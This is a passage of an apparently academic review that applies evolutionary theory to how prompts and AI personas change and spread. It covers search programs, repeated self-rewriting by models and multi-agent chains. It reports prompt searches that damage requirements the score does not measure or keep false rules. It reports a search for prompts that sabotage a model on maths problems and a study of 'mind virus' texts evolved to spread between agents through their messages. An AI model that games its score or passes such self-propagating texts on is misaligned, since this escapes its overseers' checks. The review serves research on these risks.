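Averages over whole runs do not show which changes to a prompt are useful. In *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (May 2026), Gong and Wen compared successive versions of prompts from real searches, with 2,095 pairs in their main analysis. They checked whether accuracy changed more after one type of edit than after others, and weighted the comparison to account for differences such as prompt length and previous accuracy.

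Four associations survived correction for the number of comparisons:

| Edit | Type of task | Difference in accuracy change |
|---|---|---|
| Added general directives such as "make sure to" or "do not" | Arithmetic word problems | −10.3 points |
| Added requests to be brief or simple | Logic | −8.3 points |
| More redundant or irrelevant material | Step-by-step symbol tasks | −6.0 points |
| More encouragement to monitor one's own reasoning | Step-by-step symbol tasks | +6.2 points |

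Gong and Wen suggest that requests for brevity may suppress the written reasoning that a model needs on logic problems. That is plausible, but the study is observational, and search programs tend to add directives after a prompt has been failing. The directives may therefore be a response to poor performance rather than its cause. The arithmetic result also depends mostly on one of two sets of problems. The models started with 97% accuracy on arithmetic, so an edit could lower accuracy much more than it could raise it. Gong and Wen found that room for improvement explained little of the variation across all tasks, but it could still matter for arithmetic.

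### What happens when the model changes?

Prompts often keep some of their value on a new model. Agrawal and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 Mini with unchanged prompts that GEPA had evolved for Qwen3 8B. GPT-4.1 Mini's average score rose by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts evolved on GPT-4.1 Mini itself.

Transfer was less reliable in chess. Out of 49 pairings of a prompt with a model it had not evolved on, accuracy rose in 31, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. The prompt behind Flash Lite's large gain made five of the seven other models worse. A prompt from one of the weakest systems, Jev 1.13, improved all seven. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro from 14.5% to 17.6%, more than any search on that model had achieved on average. These figures may be slightly too favourable because Lesort and colleagues chose which prompts to transfer by their scores on the same test puzzles.

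Even small changes to a model can make a prompt less effective. In Tiwari and colleagues' combined training on the code task, accuracy was 42.8% when GEPA updated the prompts every six steps and 39.9% when it updated them every 48 steps. On the hard version of HoVer, replacing the prompt that had evolved alongside the model with one evolved for the original model lowered accuracy from 21.2% to 17.9%.

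### What the score leaves out

A prompt usually includes requirements that the test doesn't measure. The model might have to cite its sources, keep to a format and admit when it cannot answer, while the search program checks only whether the answer is right. Han and Kim tested what happens to the unmeasured requirements. They fixed their hypotheses, measures and statistical tests before the main runs.

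GEPA and two other search programs ran on three tasks, three times each. On HotpotQA, the starting prompt asked for only a single block of structured data (JSON). The block had to contain an answer of at most 20 words and the titles of the supporting articles, and to say when a question was unanswerable. As feedback, the programs received only the share of answers that were exactly correct. Simple code then checked every requirement for each test question. Net regression was the number of questions on which a requirement newly failed, minus the number on which it was newly met, as a share of all questions.

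All three programs raised the share of correct answers on HotpotQA by 21 to 34 points. Net regression on citations was 10.7 points in the mildest case, 22.3 for GEPA, and 41.6 in the worst case. The searches had damaged requirements they were not scored on, by the criterion set in advance.

Han and Kim then found from the failed outputs that the model had not become worse at citing. The new prompts led it to reason in writing before giving the structured block, even though nearly all of these prompts still contained the original instruction to output only the block. The study cut off every response at 200 tokens, so in 14% to 47% of cases the block never appeared. The checking code counted each of those responses as failing every content requirement.

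With a limit of 1,024 tokens, all the responses contained a readable block and the citation problem disappeared. The share of correct answers rose further, to 62.2% for GEPA. But the model still broke the format rule by writing out its reasoning first, in 39% of responses with GEPA's prompts compared with 3% originally. This is a fault for software that expects only the structured block, but the score that guided the search does not measure it.

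The evidence for damage is narrower than the first result suggests, because it comes from one model and mainly one task, with small search budgets. Of the other two tasks, one showed no such regression and the other left almost no room for improvement. Larger searches might find prompts with different side effects.

Adding the neglected requirements to the score, so that any violation reduced an answer's score to zero, raised GEPA's share of strictly valid outputs on HotpotQA from 19% to 74% but lowered its share of correct answers from 53.6% to 47.4%.

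False statements can also survive if they help on the test. Zhang and colleagues found evolved mathematics prompts with rules that are not always true. One prompt presented a formula as giving the largest whole number that divides every value of a certain polynomial, but the formula gives only a lower bound. The rule could still be useful on most of the training problems, and the search did not separately check whether it was true.

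Selection can also produce harmful prompts if the score rewards failure. Agrawal and colleagues had GEPA search for prompts that made GPT-5 Mini fail at AIME problems without contradicting the task. The program added trivia, including the fact that honey never spoils, around the instruction on how to format the answer. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model copied the answer placeholder instead of filling it in.

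### What do these speeds measure?

All these rates describe improvement on a particular score, and a closely related skill may not improve with it. Lesort and colleagues tested this by having three of the models play up to ten moves from standard openings against Stockfish, a strong chess program. They measured how much worse each move was than Stockfish's preferred one. Flash Lite's best search method had raised its puzzle accuracy from 26.3% to 33.9%, but its average loss per move fell only from 56.0 to 52.7 hundredths of a pawn, a difference well within the range of chance. The other two models didn't play significantly better either.

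Whether people copy a prompt has much less to do with its puzzle score than skill at chess does. A page of advice on writing search queries may add 20 points on HotpotQA but give nobody a reason to repost it. A prompt that gives a chatbot an appealing character may spread widely without improving its answers to any test questions. The speeds measured here show how quickly a program can adapt a prompt when it can score each version within minutes, not how quickly it could make a prompt more likely to be copied.

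## What determines the speed of adaptation?

Points gained on a test and copies made on a forum are different units, so comparing how fast they increase requires a theory that covers both. Evolutionary biology has such a theory, expressed in a few short formulas.

### Selection and change during copying

Price (1970), in *Selection and Covariance*, split the change in a population into two parts. In the notation common today, the equation is

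Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*) / *w̄*

Here *z* is any measurable trait of a prompt, such as its length in words. The bar marks an average over all the prompts in circulation, so Δ*z̄* is the change in average length from one generation to the next. A prompt's fitness, *w*, is the number of copies it leaves. Cov(*w*, *z*) is the covariance of fitness and length, which is positive if longer prompts tend to leave more copies and negative if they tend to leave fewer. Δ*z* without the bar is the difference in length between a prompt and its copies, and E is the average over all prompts. The factor *w* gives more weight to prompts with many copies.

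The covariance term in Price's equation measures selection. *Price's equation made clear* describes this term as the change that comes from some things becoming more common than others, and the other term as all remaining change. For prompts, the remaining change is whatever happens to the text during copying.

Suppose three prompts of 10, 20 and 30 words leave one, two and three copies. Average length is 20 words and average fitness is 2. The covariance is the average of *w* × *z* (46.67) minus the product of the two averages (40), or 6.67. Dividing by the average fitness gives 3.33, the number of words that selection alone would add to the average prompt. But if everyone who pastes a prompt also cuts five words from it, the copying term is −5, and the average falls to 18.33 words even though the longest prompt left the most copies.

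Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, simulated this conflict with songs, counting a song as simpler if its notes were more predictable. Each generation had 1,000 singers, and each new singer learned from five singers in the previous generation. In one version, learners preferred teachers with simple songs. In another, they chose teachers at random but simplified the songs slightly. In a third, they preferred teachers with elaborate songs but simplified what they learned enough to more than offset that preference. Over 20 generations, the songs became simpler in almost the same way in all three versions. Mesoudi's simulation had already shown that selection and biased copying can each produce the same trend separately. Nettle's third version shows that a trend can also run against the selection acting at the time.

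Geneticists can usually ignore the copying term because the machinery that copies DNA works the same way regardless of the content. How people and language models copy a prompt depends on its content, so a study of prompts has to measure both terms.

Price also suggested checking any claim about selection by imagining a scatter plot of number of offspring against the trait. If the best straight line through the points would be flat, selection is not changing the trait, and the claim is probably wrong. The claim that selection is making shared personas more manipulative therefore implies that, among the versions now in circulation, the more manipulative ones leave more copies.

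The equation describes a past generation and cannot predict the next one, because both terms may change. It does show why selection slows as it succeeds. If the trait is fitness itself, the selection term becomes the variance of fitness divided by its average. Suppose half the population is a prompt that leaves two copies and half is a prompt that leaves three. Average fitness then rises by 0.1 copies in a generation. Five generations later, when the better prompt makes up 88% of the population, the rise is only 0.04. Without new variants, the rise eventually falls to zero, which resembles the plateaus in the prompt searches.

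### Guided variation

A language model that rewrites a prompt towards a goal contributes to adaptation through the copying term. Boyd and Richerson, in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), call this kind of change guided variation. Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015), in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, explain that in guided variation people alter what they have learned in a consistent direction, by trial and error or by reasoning, and others then copy them without preferring one version to another. If everybody alters the trait in the same direction, the population converges quickly on what they favour, without selection.

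Selection needs differences between variants, while guided variation works even when the population is uniform. If a whole forum uses the same prompt, there are no variants to select among, but a user who sees why the prompt fails can still fix it.

This weakens the argument that deliberate search must be faster than casual copying. The argument depends on stronger selection and less noise, which both affect the selection term. GEPA also has a large copying term because it rewrites prompts based on their failures, but Price's equation doesn't imply that a program's copying term is larger than a person's. A user who knows exactly what they want from a chatbot might improve a prompt more in one edit than a model would in ten.

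Acerbi and colleagues use "guided variation" only for changes that lead towards something more useful or adaptive, so agents that consistently rewrite a message just to make it more palatable do not qualify. Even an improvement may not help a prompt spread. When someone trims a shared prompt to suit their own job, it becomes better adapted to that job, but fewer people may want the new version.

The two terms are easy to confuse in practice. Price warned that the simple form of the equation, with selection alone, requires counting all offspring at conception. If some die before the count, their deaths show up in the copying term. GEPA discards most failed rewrites after six rollouts, so someone who examined only the prompts in its pool would miss those failures and overrate the rewriting model. Forums pose the same problem, because people post the version that worked and delete the others.

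### How luck weakens selection

Plant and animal breeders predict the result of one round of selection with the breeder's equation:

*R* = *h*²*S*

The selection differential, *S*, is how far the average of the chosen parents exceeds the average of the whole population. *Multiscale selection in spatially structured populations* also calls Price's selection term the selection differential. The response, *R*, is how far the average of the next generation exceeds that of the present one. The heritability, *h*², is the share of the parents' advantage that their offspring keep. For example, if a cow gave a lot of milk because of a good summer, her calves don't inherit that advantage.

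A prompt's test score has the same weakness. Suppose a program has a large pool of prompts whose true success rates average 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. It tests each prompt, keeps the fifth with the highest scores and copies them without changes. The lucky part of a score disappears at the next test, so *h*² is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences. Assuming bell-shaped distributions, the equation gives:

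| Answers per prompt | Apparent lead of the chosen prompts (*S*) | *h*² | Real gain (*R*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 15.7 points | 0.2 | 3.1 points |
| 100 | 9.9 points | 0.5 | 4.9 points |
| 400 | 7.8 points | 0.8 | 6.3 points |
| Unlimited | 7.0 points | 1.0 | 7.0 points |

The shortest test produces the most impressive lead and the smallest gain.

When people copy prompts, luck lowers the response if it replaces choice. If half of all reposts go to whatever happens to be at the top of the page, only the other half depend on what the prompts contain, so *S* falls by half and *R* falls with it. Luck can also make the number of copies more uneven without favouring any kind of prompt, as when a popular account happens to share one. This doesn't change the average response, but it makes the response vary more from one generation to the next, which matters most for variants that are still rare.

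A program needs roughly 1,570 answers from each prompt to distinguish a 50% success rate from a 55% one, and about 390 from each to distinguish 50% from 60%. Both figures assume an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none.

A search needs less confidence than that, however. When each prompt is scored on 100 answers, the 55% prompt will outscore the 50% prompt about three times in four, which is often enough for the search to make progress.

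A crowd of careless users can also select the better prompt, though more slowly. Suppose everyone in a large community picks two prompts at random from those in circulation, tries each once, and passes on the one that worked, choosing at random if both worked or both failed. When someone compares the 55% prompt with the 50% one, the better prompt wins only 52.5% of the time. It still gains about 5% on its rival per round, and grows from 1% of the community's prompts to half in about 94 rounds. If everyone tried each prompt 100 times, it would take about 11 rounds. Noisy selection therefore takes more generations, but it can take fewer runs of the model, in this case about 190 per user compared with 2,200.

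### How long does a takeover take?

Haldane (1924), in *A Mathematical Theory of Natural and Artificial Selection*, derived some of the early formulas for the effect of selection. He found that selection of a given strength is most effective when sexual reproduction does not affect the trait. A pasted prompt usually has one parent, so the simplest case applies. Smith, Doulcier and colleagues (2026), in *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, give the standard rule for it:

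*p*(*t* + 1) = *p*(*t*) × *w* / *w̄*

where *p*(*t*) is a variant's share of the population in generation *t*, *w* is its fitness and *w̄* is the average fitness of the population.

With only two variants, it is easier to follow the odds, *p* / (1 − *p*). If people copy one variant 20% more often than its rival, its odds grow by a factor of 1.2 in every generation. A share of 1% means odds of 1 to 99, so the variant reaches half the population when its odds have grown 99-fold, which takes ln 99 / ln 1.2, or about 25 generations. Other advantages give very different times:

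| Advantage over the rival | Generations from 1% to 50% | Generations from one in a million to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 460 | 1,390 |
| 5% | 94 | 283 |
| 20% | 25 | 76 |
| 50% | 11 | 34 |
| 100% | 7 | 20 |

A search program that keeps only the best scorer can complete the spread in one generation, whatever the size of the advantage, if its test identifies the right prompt. In Promptbreeder's contests, a successful family can at most double each generation, so its spread resembles the bottom row of the table.

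The size of the advantage affects the time much more than the starting share does. Starting from one in a million instead of one in a hundred only triples the wait, while cutting the advantage from 20% to 1% makes it 18 times as long. These times assume the advantage stays constant, but a prompt that people share because it is new would lose its advantage as it spread.

Converting generations into days also requires knowing how quickly people copy prompts. Smith and colleagues distinguish fitness per generation, *W* = *b* / *d*, from the growth rate per unit of time, *r* = *b* − *d*, where *b* is the birth rate and *d* is the death rate. Suppose each copy of a prompt leads to 0.2 new copies a day and has a 10% chance per day of no longer being seen. Then *W* is 2, *r* is 0.1 a day, and the number of copies doubles in about seven days. Doubling both rates would leave *W* at 2 but halve the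 doubling time. How soon a variant takes over depends on differences in *r* between variants. Its chance of surviving the first few generations depends on *W* and on how uneven the copying is.

### Most new variants disappear

The takeover times apply to a variant that already has many copies. A new variant starts with a single copy, so bad luck can eliminate it no matter how good it is.

In 1927, Haldane worked out how often a favourable mutation escapes being lost by chance. In the version that Smith and colleagues describe, the existing population stays constant, so each member leaves one surviving offspring on average, while a mutant with advantage *s* leaves 1 + *s*. If the number of offspring follows a Poisson distribution and *s* is small, the mutant's chance of escaping extinction is about 2*s*. A new variant with a 1% advantage therefore survives only about 2% of the time, and about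 50 such variants have to arise, on average, before one establishes itself.

Most of the losses come early. With an average of 1.01 copies, a variant has a 36% chance of leaving none at all in the first generation. By the fifth generation, 72% of such variants have disappeared, and by the tenth 83%. A 20% advantage helps a great deal, but even then only about 31% survive. (The formula would give 40%, but it is not accurate for advantages that large.)

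Copying on the internet is probably much more uneven than a Poisson distribution. For small advantages, the chance of escape is then 2*s* / *V*, where *V* is the variance in the number of copies. If one version in a hundred gets 101 copies and the rest get none, the average is still 1.01, but *V* is about 101, and the chance of escape falls from 2% to about 0.02%, or one in 5,000.

The size of the community matters too. Joshi, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context*, start from the standard formula for the chance that a single new mutant eventually takes over a whole population:

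φ = (1 − e^(−2*N*ₑ*s*/*N*)) / (1 − e^(−2*N*ₑ*s*))

*N* is the number of individuals. *N*ₑ, the effective population size, is the size of an idealized population with the same amount of drift. *N*ₑ is nearly always smaller than *N*, for instance because a few individuals leave most of the offspring. When *s* is well below 1/(2*N*ₑ), chance matters far more than selection.

In a forum with 50 equally active posters, a variant with no advantage takes over 2% of the time, because it is one of 50. A 1% advantage raises that to 3.1%, and a 1% disadvantage lowers it to 1.2%. So small groups will often end up with versions that are slightly worse at spreading than the ones they lost. In a very large community, a disadvantageous variant has almost no chance of taking over.

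Joshi and colleagues show that a variant's chance of success can exceed 2*s*, which biologists often treat as a ceiling, if the variant enlarges the whole population. Growth matters most while the variant is rare, because that is when chance is most likely to eliminate it. Similarly, a persona prompt that drew newcomers into sharing prompts might have a better chance of success than its advantage over rival prompts would suggest.

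A search program can avoid much of this loss because it can keep a new prompt until it has scored it, even if the prompt has produced no descendants. A good prompt can still fail a test by bad luck, and many must when the test has only three tasks. But the program can retest a promising candidate, whereas nobody retests a forum post that went unnoticed.

### How accurate does copying have to be?

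Every takeover time above also assumes perfect copying. Eigen (1971), in *Selforganization of Matter and the Evolution of Biological Macromolecules*, asked what happens to a self-copying molecule when its copies contain errors. Let *A* be the rate at which a favoured type produces copies, *Q* the share of those copies that are exact, and *D* the rate at which the type breaks down. The type survives in competition only if *AQ* − *D* is greater than the average surplus of production over breakdown among its competitors. If everything breaks down at the same rate, *D* cancels out and the condition becomes

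*Q* > 1 / σ

where σ is the favoured type's copying rate divided by the average rate of its competitors. This limit is the error threshold.

For prompts, *Q* is copying fidelity, the share of copies that keep the working part intact. At σ = 1.2, *Q* has to exceed 1/1.2, or 83%. Suppose people make 120 copies of a good prompt for every 100 of an equally common rival. If 80% of the 120 keep the working part, only 96 working copies result, and the good prompt loses ground even though people copy it more often.

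Above the threshold, errors still slow the spread and limit how far it can go. Eigen's equations give the following results for a variant with a 20% advantage, if damaged copies spread only as well as the rival and nobody repairs them:

| Copying fidelity | Working copies for every 100 of the rival | Final share of the population | Generations from 1% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 120 | 100% | 25 |
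| 95% | 114 | 70% | 39 |
| 90% | 108 | 40% | Never |
| 80% | 96 | 0% | Never |

The threshold also limits the length of a text. If copiers keep each word with probability *q*, and every word is essential, fidelity for a text of *n* words is *qⁿ*. With *q* at 99%, a 20% advantage can maintain about 18 words. The limit grows only with the logarithm of σ, so even a tenfold advantage can maintain only about 230. Better copying helps more, since raising *q* to 99.9% multiplies either limit by ten. A prompt that people retell from memory must therefore be short or very appealing, while one they paste can run to pages.

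Perfect copying, however, produces no new variants. Eigen concluded that evolution is fastest when copying is just accurate enough to preserve what selection has already gained, because any extra accuracy would reduce the number of mutants to select from. A search program largely avoids this trade-off because it can keep an exact copy of its best prompt while a language model writes altered ones.

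The 83% figure depends on the simplifying assumption that one version works and all the others are equally inferior. *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics* points out that most studies of the threshold assume such a single peak, and that whether a threshold exists, and where, depends on how fitness varies between sequences. *Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) shows that the threshold also shifts if later errors can restore the favoured type or if many different sequences do the same job. Prompts probably meet both conditions, because a user can put back a line that an earlier copier dropped, and a language model responds in much the same way to many paraphrases.

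Some texts may need little faithful copying to last. According to Acerbi and Mesoudi, the anthropologist Dan Sperber argues that people mostly reconstruct what they pass on. People don't retell Cinderella word for word, but they keep including the pumpkin coach and the wicked stepmother, perhaps because these are easy to remember. A persona might last in the same way if models tend to produce it from many different prompts.

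Crossing the threshold does not end the copying either. Bull and colleagues distinguish the loss of the favoured type from the extinction of the whole population, so a prompt can lose the lines that made it effective and still circulate in a weaker form. They also show that there can be several thresholds at successively higher error rates, so a seed might lose its exact wording at one and the character it calls up only at a higher one.

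### Quantities to compare

No single number gives the speed of adaptation. Strong selection achieves little if new variants are rare, and a large supply of variants achieves little if copying destroys them. A comparison between a search program and a community that copies prompts needs five quantities:

| Quantity | In a search program | When people or agents copy prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Supply of variants | New prompts per generation, and the share that beat their parents | Altered copies per generation, and the share that spread better than the original |
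| Strength of selection | Lead of the chosen prompts over the rest of the pool | Copies that one variant leaves, relative to its rivals |
| Noise | Luck in the scores, which depends on the number of answers per prompt | Share of copying that has nothing to do with content, and the variance in copies per version |
| Copying fidelity | Share of rewrites that keep the working part, and whether the program also stores the original | Share of copies that keep the working part |
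| Generation time | Time to write and score a new set of prompts | Time between receiving a prompt and passing it on |

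## How do prompts change when nothing selects among them?

Suppose each AI agent in a chain rewrites a text once and passes it to the next, whatever the text says. Every version then leaves exactly one descendant, so all versions have the same fitness and the selection term in Price's equation is zero. Any change comes from chance or from the rewriting. Experiments of this kind provide a baseline. If prompts in a forum change in the same way as texts in the chain, selection isn't needed to explain the change.

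### Chance alone

*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) models how text changes by chance alone. In the simplest version, a program counts how often each word occurs in a text, writes a new text by drawing words at those rates, then repeats the process on the new text. As in any drift, a word's expected frequency stays the same, but a rare word can vanish. If a word makes up a share *p* of the old text and the new text has *M* words, the chance that the new text lacks it is (1 − *p*)^*M*. For a word that occurs once in 1,000, that chance is 37% when the new text has 1,000 words and 0.7% when it has 5,000. If the new text replaces the old one entirely, a lost word cannot return.

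Chance can also produce agreement. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) studied language-model agents that repeatedly propose names for the same object, with no reward and no right answer. The agents can settle on a shared name even if no name has an advantage. Chance then determines which one they choose, though it matters less in larger populations.

### Models that read their own output

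When language models do the rewriting, transmission bias can add up over many steps. Stenzel, Zorn and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Replicating Prompts for Large Language Models*, tested this in two ways. In a "monologue", a model with no memory of earlier steps answers a text, and its answer becomes the next input. In a "soup", the program repeatedly picks a random text from a pool, gives it to a randomly chosen model with another text from the pool as context, and replaces the first text with the model's answer.

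Stenzel and colleagues ran each model with 15 random seeds and counted a monologue as converged when the same text appeared at least four times at a constant interval, with or without other texts in between. Qwen 1.5 (0.5 billion parameters) converged after a median of 13 steps, TinyDolphin (1.1 billion) after a median of 21, and Mistral (7 billion) after an average of about 191. In one example, TinyDolphin started from a random string of letters and numbers and within seven steps was exchanging thanks and offers of help with itself.

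The criterion requires identical wording, so it probably makes Mistral look more inventive than it was. One of its monologues began with the question of whether AI will take over the world. By steps 119 to 121, every message was a call for ethical collaboration, with only small changes in wording, such as "vital" in place of "essential".

A soup of all three models began with passages from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in different languages. TinyDolphin answered everything in English, so the other languages soon disappeared. The text ended up being about faulty CSS, the code that controls how web pages look.

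Some selection is possible in the soup, unlike in the monologue, because a text that models tend to repeat when it is in their context can replace its neighbours. Stenzel and colleagues suggest that some patterns become established because they contain requests for other agents to repeat them. Their examples give little support for this, since neither polite offers of help nor remarks about CSS contain such requests.

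These models are small and old, but larger ones also converge. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), eight models, including GPT-4o, paraphrased sentences 15 times in a row. The texts soon alternated between two forms, so that each paraphrase resembled the one two steps before it. Switching between models or between instructions did not break the cycle. However, the program generated ten paraphrases at each step and kept the one to which the model assigned the highest probability, which is a form of selection. Choosing one at random instead weakened the cycle.

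Convergence also depends on how a model picks its words. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) ran 50 rounds of rephrasing. When the models always took the most probable next piece of text, most sentences quickly reached a fixed form or a short cycle. One model kept alternating between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue." When the models sampled from the probabilities, as chatbots normally do, they produced many more distinct sentences. Whole paragraphs rarely recurred word for word, although single sentences within them often did.

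*Mutation Without Variation* (Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky, 2026) comes closest to an evolutionary search without selection. The researchers had language models mutate short computer programs 300 times in a row and accepted every valid change. In the main experiment, with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, 71% of the 150 chains visited fewer than 100 different programs, and most chains found few new ones after the first 50 to 100 steps. A traditional operator, which replaces part of a program with random code, visited about 270 different programs in the same number of steps.

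Models produced an average of 269 different programs when asked for "exploratory modifications" and 52 when asked for "a small mutation". Newer or larger models did not reliably keep producing new programs for longer. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six different programs in 300 steps, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning on kept producing new ones almost to the end. Gurkan and colleagues ran each combination of model and instruction only once in this comparison, so the ranking of models is uncertain.

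### Telephone games

Psychologists have long studied memory and rumour by passing stories along chains of people, as in the game of telephone. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) had a language model summarize such stories. According to the review *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, the model showed many of the same tendencies as human participants, such as keeping negative, social and stereotypical information more often than other kinds.

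In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran 50-step chains with six models and 20 starting texts, five times each. The agents had to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. At every step, the researchers measured toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, difficulty and length.

To find where the texts were heading, they fitted a straight line to the start and end values of each trait:

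end = *I* + *s* × start

If *s* is between −1 and 1, repeating the process converges to *I* / (1 − *s*), which they call the position of an attractor. The attractor's strength is 1 − |*s*|. Suppose texts that require 8 and 20 years of schooling end up requiring 11 and 14. Then *s* is 0.25, *I* is 9, the attractor is at 12 years and its strength is 0.75.

Toxicity had the strongest attractors and quickly fell to nearly zero. Attraction was weakest when agents had to preserve the meaning and strongest when they could continue the text freely. Other traits moved in different directions depending on the model. For example, GPT-3.5 made texts shorter on average, and GPT-4o mini made them longer. The method fits a straight line, so it can find only one attractor even where there are two. With two of the Llama models, positivity split into two clusters, and the fitted position may lie between them,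 where few texts ended up.

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) used longer chains and a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash. They gave each agent a text and told it to share the important parts with the next agent. One starting text was a 195-word news article about library renovations, with 26 marked details. The agents passed it on 100 times in each of 100 runs. About two thirds of the details disappeared within 20 passes, after which the number remaining stayed near nine. The final texts had about 50 words.

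Although nothing selected among whole texts, the agents did favour some details *within* a text. The name of the city survived in every run, whereas half the hedges, such as "likely to increase", were gone after a single pass. The instruction to share only the important parts must account for some of the loss. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that restrictive instructions and less random word choice reduced distortion in repeated translation.

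In another experiment, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absolutely certain. The versions initially scored between 2.4 and 7.2 for assertiveness on a scale from 0 to 10. After 100 passes, they all scored about 4.4, and the variance between them had fallen by 98.5%.

### Models that talk to themselves

Two copies of a model in conversation also tend to settle into a recurring state, although here each copy can still read the earlier messages. The best-known case is Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic. According to the summary in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026), when two copies talked freely, more than 90% of conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to strings of symbols. Anthropic named this the "spiritual bliss" attractor. It also appeared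 within 50 turns in about 13% of test conversations where the model had a specific task or role, according to a passage from Anthropic's report quoted on Astral Codex Ten.

Later models have other favourite subjects. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of Anthropic's tests in 2026, covers 200 conversations of 30 turns for each model:

| Model | Most common topic | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
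| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consciousness | about 72% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Consciousness | about 35% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself | about 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Performativity | about 46% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty | about 50% |

The 35% for Opus 4 does not necessarily contradict the earlier 90%, because one figure measures main topics and the other measures how many conversations followed a certain course.

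Ko and Geiping tested models from several companies in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. When a model debated a copy of itself, its last messages had a recognizable style, distinct from the other models' styles. This happened with both neutral and opposing roles, and repeated runs ended in similar places. When two different models debated, their last messages were on average 24% closer together than when each debated itself. The influence was often one-sided. Claude Haiku changed least and led its partners to comment on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano changed most.

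A persona that seems to become established in many separate chats may therefore get its character from the model. If users moved its seed to another company's model, the persona might drift towards a different style, even if the seed stayed the same.

### Why do texts converge?

An attractor is a state, or a small set of states, that a repeated process approaches from many starting points. When a model repeatedly rewrites a text, the attractor is whatever the model tends to write. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) summarizes the theory behind this, called iterated learning. When each learner sees only what the previous one produced, the chain moves towards what the learners already expect and away from the original evidence.

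A weak tendency is enough. Suppose each rewrite moves some trait, such as assertiveness, a fraction *k* of the way towards the model's preferred value *a*. After *t* rewrites, a text that started at *x*₀ has reached

*x_t* = *a* + (1 − *k*)^*t* (*x*₀ − *a*)

In the sweetener experiment, the gap between the more cautious and the more confident half of the texts shrank over 100 passes from 3.06 points to 0.25, about 8% of its original size. A steady *k* of 2.5% would produce that result. At that rate, half the gap would close in about 27 passes, though a reader who compared one version with the next would hardly notice the change.

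Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares the bliss conversations to AI images copied over and over, which often end as caricatures. Ko and Geiping describe the proposed explanation as a build-up of small biases, in which each copy of the model slightly amplifies the other's positive tone. The explanation is plausible but unproven.

Wang and colleagues found more direct evidence that texts move towards what models tend to write. Perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well, fell as the paraphrasing went on, even when measured with a model that had written none of the texts. Attractors thus seem to be partly common to many models and partly specific to each. The same tendency may explain why the American-dominance text lost its political content, and why certain themes recur in texts that spread between agents.

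### How to tell convergence from adaptation

Convergence can be mistaken for adaptation. When unrelated species independently develop the same form, as sharks and dolphins did, biologists usually infer that selection favoured it in both. With language models, separate chains can reach the same form just because the same model rewrote them. The formula above also gives fast early change followed by a plateau, the same shape as the learning curves in prompt searches.

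To tell convergence from adaptation, a researcher could start many chains from different texts and let them run. The researcher would then give fresh agents or users either a starting text or a final text, without telling them which, and count how many pass it on. If the final texts resemble each other but are not copied more often than the starting texts, the chains have converged without adapting.

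The starting texts should include some that spread well and some that spread poorly. Suppose 5 in 100 users share one text, 15 in 100 share another, and rewriting turns both into a text that 10 in 100 share. A study that started with only the first text would find that rewriting doubled the sharing rate, but the average change across both texts is zero.

A real gain in sharing could occur without selection, because the style a model tends to produce might happen to appeal to people. Measuring the effect of selection requires a second set of chains with the same starting texts and rewriting model, in which only the versions that users choose to share continue. If sharing rises from 10 to 12 in 100 without selection and from 10 to 18 in 100 with it, selection accounts for roughly 6 of the 8 additional shares.

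None of the chain experiments described here could measure which texts would spread better, because they passed on every text by design. Ghafouri and Ferrara showed people texts from before and after 100 passes, and the participants rated the final texts as more credible and polished but remembered fewer facts from them. Credibility might encourage sharing, but the participants only read and rated the texts.

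But convergence can improve copying fidelity. Once a text reaches a form that a model reproduces exactly, further rewriting no longer damages it. In the earlier example, a prompt copied 120 times at 80% fidelity left 96 working copies. A text copied only 100 times would leave more if the model reproduced it intact every time. Rewriting alone can therefore produce texts that do well once selection begins.

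### How fast is the change?

Models can change a text a great deal in 20 rounds of copying. Agents that answer within seconds could complete those rounds in minutes, while users who each waited a week before sharing a model's rewrite would need about five months. If users pasted the text without having a model rewrite it, these changes would not occur.

This speed is not directly comparable to that of a prompt search, because the chain experiments measure how far a text moves from its original form, while the speed of adaptation is the rate at which its fitness rises. The library article lost most of its details in 20 passes, but nothing suggests that agents became more likely to pass it on. Adding just one line to a prompt might double the number of people who share it. If shared personas changed beyond recognition within a month, that alone would not show that they had adapted faster than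 a deliberate search could.

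## What happens when fitness is spread between AI agents?

*Mind Viruses* comes closest to comparing deliberate search with undirected selection on the same task. Papadopoulos and colleagues use "mind virus" to mean an idea or goal that leads the agents that adopt it to pass it on. A search program first evolved texts that spread well between agents. The researchers then passed four of those texts along chains of agents for 20 hops, with no program rewriting or scoring them. A text continued only if the next agent took it up, so texts that agents ignored or refused died out.

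### Searching inside a team

The first experiments used six agents working together on a software project. Each had 30 turns, took tasks from a shared queue and could message the others privately. The researchers put the text being tested into one agent's system prompt and removed all of that agent's tools except messaging, so at first the text could spread only through conversation.

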